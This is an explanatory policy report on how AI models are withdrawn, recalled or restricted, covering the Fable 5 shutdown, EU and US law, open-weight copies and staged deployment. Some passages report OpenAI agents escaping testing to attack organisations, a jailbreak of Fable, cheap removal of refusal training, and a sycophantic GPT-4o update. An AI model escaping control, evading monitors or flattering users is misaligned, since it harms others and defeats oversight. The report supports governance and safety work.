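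Anthropic had more to lose than most of its customers. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove notes that those plans would suffer if investors thought the government could switch off its models at any time. A provider in that position has a strong reason to resist withdrawing a model voluntarily, even if the technical work takes only a few hours.

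### Switching off a model after years of use

In none of these cases had businesses relied on the withdrawn model for years and had no replacement for it. The closest case was GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored within days because enough people depended on it after 15 months of use, although OpenAI considered its successor better. More people might object to such a removal now. Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, up from 500 million in April.

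Evidence about firms is more mixed. The payments company Ramp analysed spending by 70,000 American businesses and found that Fable's share of their spending on Anthropic's products levelled off at 11% after the model returned. Channel 24's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*, which reports the figure, attributes this mainly to Fable's high price. Many firms save the most expensive model for difficult tasks and use cheaper ones for the rest, so losing the newest model would be inconvenient but would leave most of their work unaffected.

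Many large firms also buy from more than one provider. The investment firm a16z found that 81% of the enterprises it studied in 2026 used three or more families of models, according to DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot*. But a16z invests in AI companies, and its figure doesn't show that these firms could easily switch. A bank might use one company's model to write software and another's to answer customers. If it lost the customer-service model, it would have to rewrite the instructions for a replacement, connect it to the bank's records, and check that its answers were accurate. Smaller firms may have only one provider and nobody free to set up a replacement.

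Replacing one version of a model with another will probably remain fairly easy, since providers do it regularly and customers expect it. Switching off all of a major provider's models would be much harder. By July 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year. If its models were switched off, all its customers would need a substitute at the same time, and rivals might not have enough computing power to serve them.

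A withdrawn model's substitutes could also be withdrawn. Anthropic argued that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry, because every company's safeguards have similar weaknesses. That argument served Anthropic's interests, but Jassy had also warned Bessent about other companies' models. Using three American providers protects a customer well against a fault in one model, but much less against an order that applies to all three.

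An open-weight model running on a firm's own computers would keep working after such an order. Some businesses already appear to use Chinese open models for routine work, mostly to save money, according to Ramp's data. A firm worried about another overnight shutdown has a further reason to do the same. If enough firms do, sudden withdrawals of hosted models will become less disruptive, but governments will have less control over which models people use.

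## Who can legally order an AI model off the market

US officials got Fable 5 taken offline within hours, but lawyers still dispute whether the officials had the authority to demand it. The European Union has an explicit legal power to have AI models withdrawn or recalled, but has apparently never used it.

Even when the legal power to order a model off the market is clear, the order binds only the company that receives it, so it may not apply to copies that other people have downloaded.

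### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI *systems*, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants, separately from the *general-purpose models* that many of them run on. It defines withdrawal and recall in roughly their ordinary senses rather than the FDA's. A recall can mean getting a system back from the businesses that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. These definitions mention only systems, so it is less clear what recalling a model would involve.

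The European Commission holds the power over general-purpose models. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, it may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its global annual turnover under *Article 101*. For Anthropic, the maximum would be about $2 billion if its revenue stayed at the July 2026 rate for a year. But a provider could in principle pay the fine and keep the model on the market.

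The Commission would normally take several steps before making such a request. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can demand information from the provider, then evaluate the model itself if the answers aren't good enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the rules, in force since August 2026, on how providers must give access for these evaluations. The Commission can then hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

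The dialogue is optional. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but the article sets no such condition for withdrawal or recall, even though these are much harsher. A provider would presumably argue that the Commission still needs an evaluation before it can order a recall. The provider would also have a right to be heard, because providers get the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product safety checks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Those rules normally give a company at least ten working days to respond, but in an emergency an authority can act first and hear the company afterwards.

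These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, and the Commission sent its first formal requests for information later that month. On 11 September, a journalist asked about the OpenAI agents that had broken out of their test environment and attacked other organisations. The Commission's spokesman replied that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quoted a spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information". Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January.

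A recall might not be much use in that case, because the attacks happened during the companies' own testing. An order to take a model off the market does not stop its developer from running it privately.

National authorities in the EU can have a high-risk AI system withdrawn or recalled if its provider leaves out required paperwork and doesn't fix the problem in time, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 83*. The EU can also prohibit a whole class of systems. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned the sale and use of AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission began by questioning Apple, Google and Meta about "nudification" apps on their services, presumably because a few large companies are easier to find than every app's developer.

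### Orders from Italy and China

Italy's data protection authority stopped an AI service without using a law about AI. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, because it said OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

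The Italian order was quick and fairly effective, but it dealt with privacy rather than dangerous abilities, and ChatGPT stayed available elsewhere. In January 2025 the same authority issued a similar order against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had argued European law didn't apply to it. DeepSeek had published the weights of its best-known model ten days earlier, so people in Italy could still download and run the model themselves.

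China has a more general power. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, officials can order a provider to suspend a service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked.

### The legal basis of the Fable 5 order

The US Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the National Law Review calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

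The Commerce Department cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets officials require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The order was much broader than that regulation suggests. It covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, wherever they lived, so Canadians needed a licence just as Russians did. In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that officials had some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, given what the models could reportedly do. But it knows of no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement because of that concern.

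Lawyers raised a more basic objection, that using a model over a network may not be an export. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but a Fable user never receives the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown points to three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce took the view that remote use of cloud software isn't an export.

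Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a reply the government might make based on *distillation*, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If this transfers the model's abilities, access looks more like a release of the technology. The essay argues that this reply would probably fail. Under the rules on ordinary software, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program doesn't count as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code.

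Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is somewhat more sympathetic to the government and considers the legal framework at least plausible. He suggests that some of a model's answers, such as code for breaking into a computer, might be controlled technology. That argument would help the government more if the order had covered only dangerous answers, but Commerce required a licence for the models themselves. Although the weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as an export, controlling them alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff. Commerce therefore had its weakest legal case for ordinary users, the group it was most worried about.

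Congress seems to have shared some of these doubts. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill doesn't prove that Commerce lacked the power, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. In November Commerce issued a rule on remote use of advanced chips, but it works by requiring licences for chips that go into certain data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the same rule formally removed the export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created and the Trump administration had never enforced.

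Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, claiming among other things that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on that claim.

### Voluntary testing and proposed shutdown powers

Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed an executive order on testing the most advanced models. According to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*, the testing order lets the government examine them for national security risks for up to a month before release, but developers don't have to take part. It therefore gave officials no new power to act on any problems they found.

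Companies may still comply with a request that has no legal force. That same month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI agreed but said it didn't want this to become the long-term arrangement. OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor's best models, which must have made the request harder to refuse. The accord that Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed in September is also voluntary, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

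As of early December 2026, no federal or state law appears to give officials a general power to recall an AI model. The main state laws on frontier AI, in California and New York, mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Regulators can, however, act against a car or medical device that contains faulty AI, and the Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models they built with improperly obtained data. In 2021, for example, the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had developed from users' pictures.

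Two bills in Congress would create broader powers. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because this power covers internal use, it could apply to a model that escapes during testing.

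The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain serious incidents. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes some large gaps in the bill. It excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI had disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. It also applies only to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned it at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue requirement could exclude a model as new as Fable 5 was, or an open-weight model that its developer gives away.

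The Kill Switch bill was still in committee in late November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one of the FRONTIER Act's two authors was rewriting it and might proceed without the other. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump has resisted most measures that might slow the industry.

### Licensing AI as drugs are licensed

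A recall power lets officials act once a model is in use. Some people would rather make developers get permission before release, as drug companies do. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine this idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Under what they call approval regulation, the government requires a minimum amount of testing and makes a licence depend at least partly on the results.

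Adding an approval requirement to recall powers would mainly shift the burden of proof from officials to the developer. With Fable 5, officials had to make their case against a product already on sale, using evidence that Anthropic disputed. Under a licensing system, Anthropic would have had to show before release that its safeguards met some standard. A licence would also have recorded what officials had accepted, which might have settled the later argument over whether they had approved Fable's release.

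Refusing a licence is also easier than withdrawing a product, because nobody depends on an unreleased product yet. A regulator could attach conditions that make a later withdrawal less disruptive, such as requiring the provider to keep an earlier version ready as a replacement. But requiring approval doesn't guarantee that a product can be withdrawn quickly. The FDA had approved the drug Makena, and still needed two and a half years to remove it after proposing to do so.

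Carpenter and Ezell are fairly cautious about using drug regulation as a model for AI. A drug trial has an endpoint, a result chosen in advance such as the number of heart attacks, but nobody has agreed what result should keep an AI model off the market. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two standards. Officials could ask whether a model gives attackers anything they can't already get elsewhere, or they could restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if that ability is available elsewhere. Anthropic's defence of Fable relied on the narrower standard. The broader one is easier to administer but might catch almost every frontier model. Hoefer still thinks there is a serious case for it, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread.

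Supporters of licensing can reply that drug regulation also began without settled endpoints. In 1938, American law began requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe. The requirement to show that they worked came only in 1962. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models before release, so a regulator could start with a few dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, and leave the rest until the tests improve. Carpenter and Ezell also emphasize learning from other kinds of AI regulation and from better evaluations. This approach seems reasonable for dangers that testers know to look for, but it wouldn't do much about the uncertainty that worries Carpenter and Ezell most, where nobody can say how likely a harm is or even list the possible harms.

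It is also hard to say what a regulator would be approving. A tablet's ingredients stay the same after approval, but developers keep updating their models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Other companies may also retrain a model or connect it to new tools. The FDA faces a milder version of this problem with medical devices that use AI, and lets manufacturers get certain future changes approved in advance, which works when they can describe those changes. A regulator could require new approval for larger updates to a chatbot, but it would have to decide which ones count as large, and OpenAI probably didn't expect its sycophantic April 2025 update to be dangerous.

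Critics also worry that licensing would protect the biggest companies, which can most easily afford the tests and lawyers. Requiring licences only for very expensive models would spare small firms, but dangerous abilities will get cheaper and may fall below the limit. A licensing office would also give officials another way to punish a company they disliked, and Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon when Commerce shut down its models. Rozenshtein notes that only days before the shutdown, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, but with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Published standards, written reasons and a right of appeal would help, and the Fable order came with very little of this. Without licensing, however, companies may receive more secret letters.

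The remaining objection is that approval delays benefits. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the stricter drug rules of 1962 had cut the number of new medicines by more than half, although other researchers replied that the number was already falling. A review lasting years would make little sense for AI models, which developers often replace within months. The month allowed under Trump's order delays benefits far less, and in the earlier worked example, waiting that long would be worthwhile if a harmful model couldn't be withdrawn. Reviewers may be able to find a jailbreak in a month, but they won't see harms that build up over years of use.

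### Copies outside the provider's control

| | Does the power exist? | Could it stop a hosted model? | Could it reach downloaded copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU request to recall a model | Yes | Yes, within the EU | No, because it binds only the provider |
| Italian data protection order | Yes | Yes, within Italy | No |
| US export controls | Disputed for remote access | Yes, as with Fable 5 | No |
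| AI Kill Switch Act | Not yet law | Yes, above its thresholds | No |
| Drug-style licence | Only a proposal | Yes | No, but a regulator could refuse release |

American export law is particularly weak against models whose weights are public. The rules exempt widely disseminated software, according to the Harvard Law Review. Anthropic might have tried to use this exemption for Fable, but it fits much better when a developer has put the weights on a public website. Publishing a model may therefore weaken the government's legal authority over it just as the developer loses practical control.

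Officials can still pursue the companies that help people find and run a model, as the Commission is doing with nudification apps. If an app store or download site removes a model, fewer new users will get it, though existing copies will remain.

Licensing might therefore matter more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a regulator can realistically prevent copying only before the weights are published. But an American licence would bind American developers, and a developer in another country could still publish a similar model for anyone to download.

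## Open-weight AI models: what happens to copies after release

A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights. It can easily delete the download page, but that affects only people who haven't downloaded the model yet. It can also post a corrected version, which helps only those who choose to install it.

### Why removing the original isn't a recall

The developer usually doesn't know who has downloaded a model, what they use it for or whether they have passed it on. A drugmaker recalling a faulty batch at least knows which wholesalers bought it.

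*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI restored the earlier version for everyone within days. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025 that had over 3 million monthly downloads from the hosting site Hugging Face. Downloads don't measure use, because one company's servers may fetch the same model many times and a single copy may serve thousands of people. Nobody knows how many copies are in use.

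Hosting sites can remove an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant barrier to many casual users. But a determined person can still get the model if somebody has stored a copy or posted it elsewhere. The provider of a hosted model can fix it for all users at once, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fix to an open-weight model works only where other developers voluntarily adopt it.

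Users retrain many of the copies for new purposes, merge them with other models, compress them to run on cheaper machines, and share the results under new names. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, counted more than 200,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face. As with thalidomide's many brand names, a warning about the original may not reach someone using a renamed version. Researchers can sometimes work out from a model's weights which model it was derived from, but Casper and colleagues say that mapping a whole hosting site this way would take millions of comparisons. Ordinary modifications often make hidden identifying marks undetectable.

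The modifications can also remove safeguards. A user can leave out any separate filter that came with the model. The model's own training to refuse dangerous requests is harder to avoid, but further training can undo it for a few hundred dollars of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026). Users sometimes weaken the refusal training by accident while adapting a model for harmless work. Only one person needs the skill to remove a safeguard, because everyone else can download the altered version.

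Unlike tablets, weights don't get used up, so a copy of a model works for as long as someone has a computer that can run it. Old models lose users as better ones appear, which gradually reduces some of the harm, but this helps least when an old model is already good enough for the harmful purpose. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

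### Removals that left copies behind

Meta lost control of its LLaMA model in 2023, even though it had not released the weights to the public. In February it offered them to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and people began sharing the files directly with one another. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but within days a programmer had released software that ran the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop. That July, Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor for almost anyone to use, including businesses.

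In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published a model called WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later, explaining that it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the weights, and they reposted them online. Microsoft noticed its mistake even faster than OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery, but it was too late to recall the model.

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for almost two years when the company Runway deleted it from Hugging Face in August 2024. Runway gave no public reason. The previous December, Stanford researchers had reported suspected images of child sexual abuse in the dataset from which the model's training data was taken. Some programs stopped working because they downloaded the model from Runway's page. Their developers only had to change the address, since other users hosted identical copies on the same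 site.

In a more recent case, Microsoft published VibeVoice, a model that can imitate a person's voice from a short recording, in August 2025. In early September the company took down the code, saying people had used the tool in ways it hadn't intended. The largest version of the model disappeared too. Users kept copies of both online and continued developing the software.

When one hosting site bans models, users may just move them to another. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Users had made sexual images without consent with many of these models. By July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them reuploaded to Hugging Face.

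These cases show that a day can be too long to wait before removing a model that many people want. They can't show how often removal fails, because they are the ones people noticed. If a developer deleted an obscure model before anyone had copied it, there would be little to report.

### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

Since developers can't rely on fixing a model after release, some researchers have tried to keep models from learning dangerous things during training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on unfiltered text, and for the others they first removed documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

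The filter searched each document for suspicious terms. The strictest version discarded every document that contained at least two, which removed about 8% of the main training text. For the last stage of training, a milder version used a small AI classifier to check the suspicious documents and keep the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

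O'Brien and colleagues then asked the models exam questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous work. In the harder of two test formats, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no decline in the models' performance on unrelated subjects.

The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. Filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, while safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the main safeguard that the study compared with filtering. This seems to be because training a model to withhold knowledge mostly hides it, whereas a filtered model has to learn it from scratch.

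The filtered models could still answer dangerous questions when the researchers included the relevant text in the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood both this and retraining. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who has found the text could read it without the model's help. That is reasonable for a single fact, but a capable model might also explain the text or combine it with others.

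OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the company filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved the text from several other biology collections. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had no substantial effect.

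The two results conflict less than they appear to. A model trained on half as many documents about a subject may still learn most of what they say, especially if the documents repeat one another. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all such documents. They also compared models that differed mainly in their training data, while gpt-oss and o4-mini probably differed in many other ways. But gpt-oss is far larger and more capable than the filtered models, and larger models may need stricter filtering because they learn more from each document. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a leading model.

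Later studies are also mixed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and also actively suppressed medical knowledge during training. In a model with a billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that filtering could be reversed fairly easily in models trained on protein sequences.

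Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best when developers can remove a whole scientific field, and poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness. It may help little against hacking, because a model that can't find security flaws can't help anyone repair them. For hosted models, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests offering a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer of an open-weight model could publish only the filtered version and keep the other on its own computers.

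Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is a substitute for recalling a model. Developers have to decide which knowledge is dangerous before they train the model, so filtering can't help with a harm they discover later.

### How long withdrawing a hosted model helps

Open-weight models also limit the benefit of withdrawing a hosted model. Withdrawal can keep a dangerous ability out of general use only until an open model with the same ability appears. If that happens a year after the hosted model's release, withdrawal helps for at most the part of that year that remains after people discover the harm and act.

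| Time from release to withdrawal | Gain if open models lag by 6 months | Gain if they lag by 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days, as with Claude Fable 5 | Almost 6 months | Almost 12 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| 9 months | None | 3 months |
| 10 years, the median for withdrawn drugs launched after 1960 | None | None |

A quick withdrawal may therefore give defenders time, for example to repair software flaws, but it would do little about an ability whose harms took years to notice.

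A 2024 analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open models lagged behind closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task (cited by Özcan and colleagues). Bengio and colleagues put the best open models about a year behind, based on Epoch's 2025 data, which combine 39 tests into one scale. Casper and colleagues estimate the lag at 6 to 12 months.

The lag for a particular danger may differ from these averages. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 was among the best at searching the web when it came out in January 2026. In Anthropic's own tests after the Fable shutdown, a later version, Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws as the jailbroken Fable, so there was no lag for those flaws, although Fable may have had other abilities that Kimi lacked.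 The lag can also be longer than test scores suggest if developers train their models to do well on well-known tests. It could also grow if the few companies that publish their best models stopped doing so.

Replication matters less when the harm comes from how a particular model behaves. OpenAI's rollback of the sycophantic GPT-4o update would have helped its users even if other companies had sold equally capable models. Those users weren't looking for flattery, so they would not all have switched to another company's model to get it.

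### The case for open release

Supporters of open weights have several strong arguments, and some of the benefits depend on the same lack of central control that prevents a recall. Researchers can study a model's internals and repeat its developer's safety tests instead of trusting the company's account of them. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a nearly state-of-the-art model.

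Running a model locally protects confidential records and lets people with poor internet connections use AI offline. Speakers of less common languages can adapt a model to their language when its developer had no commercial reason to do so. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few of these users could make their own.

Open weights also make it harder for a handful of companies and governments to control who uses AI. Because released copies can't be recalled, they protect foreign customers who worry about another shutdown like Fable 5's. The economic value of open weights is harder to establish. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight AI and had to infer its benefits from those of open-source software.

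Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers is less clear. Tse and colleagues argue that defenders can inspect and adapt a model on their own systems, so they can respond faster and depend less on a few suppliers. Zhang doubts that this will be enough in cybersecurity. An attacker needs only one flaw and can tolerate an unreliable tool, while a defender has to protect everything and can't safely use an unreliable tool on a power grid. His argument is strongest in the short term. Defenders who repair a flaw before attackers find it remove it permanently, so software could eventually become safer if enough defenders have a good tool.

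### Counting only the added risk

Many supporters of open release also argue that a new model should be judged by how much risk it adds to that already posed by search engines, textbooks and existing models. This added risk is usually called *marginal risk*. By this standard, withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already available to download.

OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss. Before release, Wallace and colleagues trained versions of the models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what a skilled attacker could achieve. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), even these versions stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to biological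 capability but wouldn't advance the frontier much.

This was an unusually careful check. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. But OpenAI ran the tests itself and also decided whether to release the model, and the result applies only to the methods it tried. A later attacker may have better methods, and OpenAI can't withdraw the model if that happens.

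Small increases in risk add up. If each of ten successive releases raised the risk of some disaster by 5% over the one before, the risk would rise by 63% in total, though every developer could truthfully say that its own model added little. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next. If developers could withdraw an earlier model that turned out to be dangerous, the baseline could fall and the problem would be smaller.

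An estimate of the risk added by releasing an open-weight model can depend as much on the baseline as on the model. The model may do nothing that the best hosted models can't, yet still add risk because no one monitors its users or can close their accounts. Comparing it with other open-weight models avoids overlooking this risk, but makes it harder to see how risk accumulates over successive releases.

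Considering marginal risk still seems better than ignoring it, because a rule that forbade any model capable of harm would forbid nearly all of them. It would be more useful if somebody also tracked the total risk. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed what they can safely release. However, one developer's restraint won't stop the trend if the others keep releasing models. In 2024 a US government review concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but it recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act later. Any restrictions imposed later can apply only to models that haven't been published yet.

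### Limited access before publishing weights

A developer that hosts a model for a few months before publishing its weights gives up some of the benefits of openness during that time, but it can still decide not to publish the weights.

The Chinese company Z.AI, which helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, followed roughly this order with its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. It first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings because of concerns about misuse, then widened access and offered the model over a network. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework recommends a staged or restricted release for models of intermediate risk and no release for the most dangerous. Özcan and colleagues similarly want developers to show that a model is safe enough before opening it. Toh and Jain want regulators rather than developers to set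 the limits, and would never release the weights of the most capable models publicly.

A developer that limits access to a model can still withdraw it only if the early users don't receive the weights. Meta gave LLaMA's weights to approved researchers and lost control of them in about a week. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Engineers are working on compromises, such as running part of a model on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's. Casper and colleagues warn that this makes the model slower and that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Encrypting a model so that it runs only with the developer's cooperation currently works for models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times smaller than the largest models.

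Few open-weight developers say whether they do any of this. Casper and colleagues examined technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and for several image and video generators, and found no mention of staged deployment. Some developers may have done it without reporting it. Others have a commercial reason not to, because a rival may publish a similar model while they spend months on a hosted trial.

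A developer also learns little from a hosted trial about what people will do with the weights. Users of the hosted version can't retrain it to remove its safeguards unless the developer lets them, so the trial may reveal no serious problems even if an altered copy would be dangerous. A developer that intends to publish the weights therefore has to test altered versions itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, while it can still keep the weights private.

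## Staged deployment of AI: what the early stages catch and miss

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it has to finish its safety testing before release. If it keeps the weights on its own computers instead, it can go on testing while people use the model, let in more users at each stage, and restrict access if something goes wrong.

A full procedure has four stages, though developers arrange them differently. At each stage, the developer needs something to measure, a result that would stop the rollout, and a fallback. The table gives examples.

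| Stage | Who uses the model | What the developer watches | What would stop the rollout | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees | Whether the model gets round its restrictions | One successful escape | Pause access and return to the previous model |
| Selected partners | Vetted organisations | What the model can do in expert hands | It finds software flaws faster than anyone can repair them | Go no further, or end the partners' access |
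| Limited public access | A small share of customers | Jailbreaks, complaints and reports of harm | A jailbreak that gives attackers a new ability | Switch off the function concerned |
| General release | Everyone | The same, plus harms that build up slowly | Reports of harm above a rate set in advance | Give everyone the earlier version |

Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result. Nothing obliged OpenAI to act on its testers' doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The developer also needs to prepare the fallback, because an earlier version is useful only if there is enough computing power to run it for everyone and customers' software still works with it.

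### Responses short of shutdown

Switching a model off can break the products that customers have built on it, so a developer with no milder option may wait too long to act. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out five kinds of response, adapted from the way cybersecurity teams respond to attacks. Developers have since used most of them.

| Response | Examples from the framework | Use by developers since |
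|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Ban an abuser, or keep only approved customers | Anthropic and OpenAI both limit their strongest hacking abilities to approved organisations |
| Restrict frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | Common, though mostly to ration computing power |
| Restrict functions | Block dangerous answers, or limit what the model can do unsupervised | Filters on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and monitors that stop suspicious tasks |
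| Restrict purposes | Prohibit use where a failure could be disastrous | Common in terms of use, but hard to check |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut its power, destroy it, or bar its return until outsiders approve | The GPT-4o rollback and the Fable 5 shutdown |

A developer can combine these responses. In one of the framework's examples, someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The company then limits the model to customers whose safety depends on it and moves everyone else to an older version until it fixes the problem.

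O'Brien, Ee and Williams suggest triggering a response automatically where people would react too slowly, since blocking a pathogen design is useless once the user has read it. But a trigger that fires too often interrupts customers needlessly and leads staff to ignore alarms. They also mention Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), smaller AI systems now check GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions and automatically stop anything that looks unauthorised. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but tasks that run through developers' own software stop. OpenAI warns that these checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

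Developers have been slower to agree that a withdrawn model can't return until outsiders approve it. Fable 5 came close, because it couldn't return without the US government's permission, but Anthropic hadn't chosen that arrangement.

The framework's two examples of early shutdowns were easy cases because neither system had been available long enough for many businesses to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it produced offensive messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made up facts, after three days. O'Brien, Ee and Williams expected companies to become more reluctant to withdraw systems as dependence grew. OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o for users who missed it supports this prediction.

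### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

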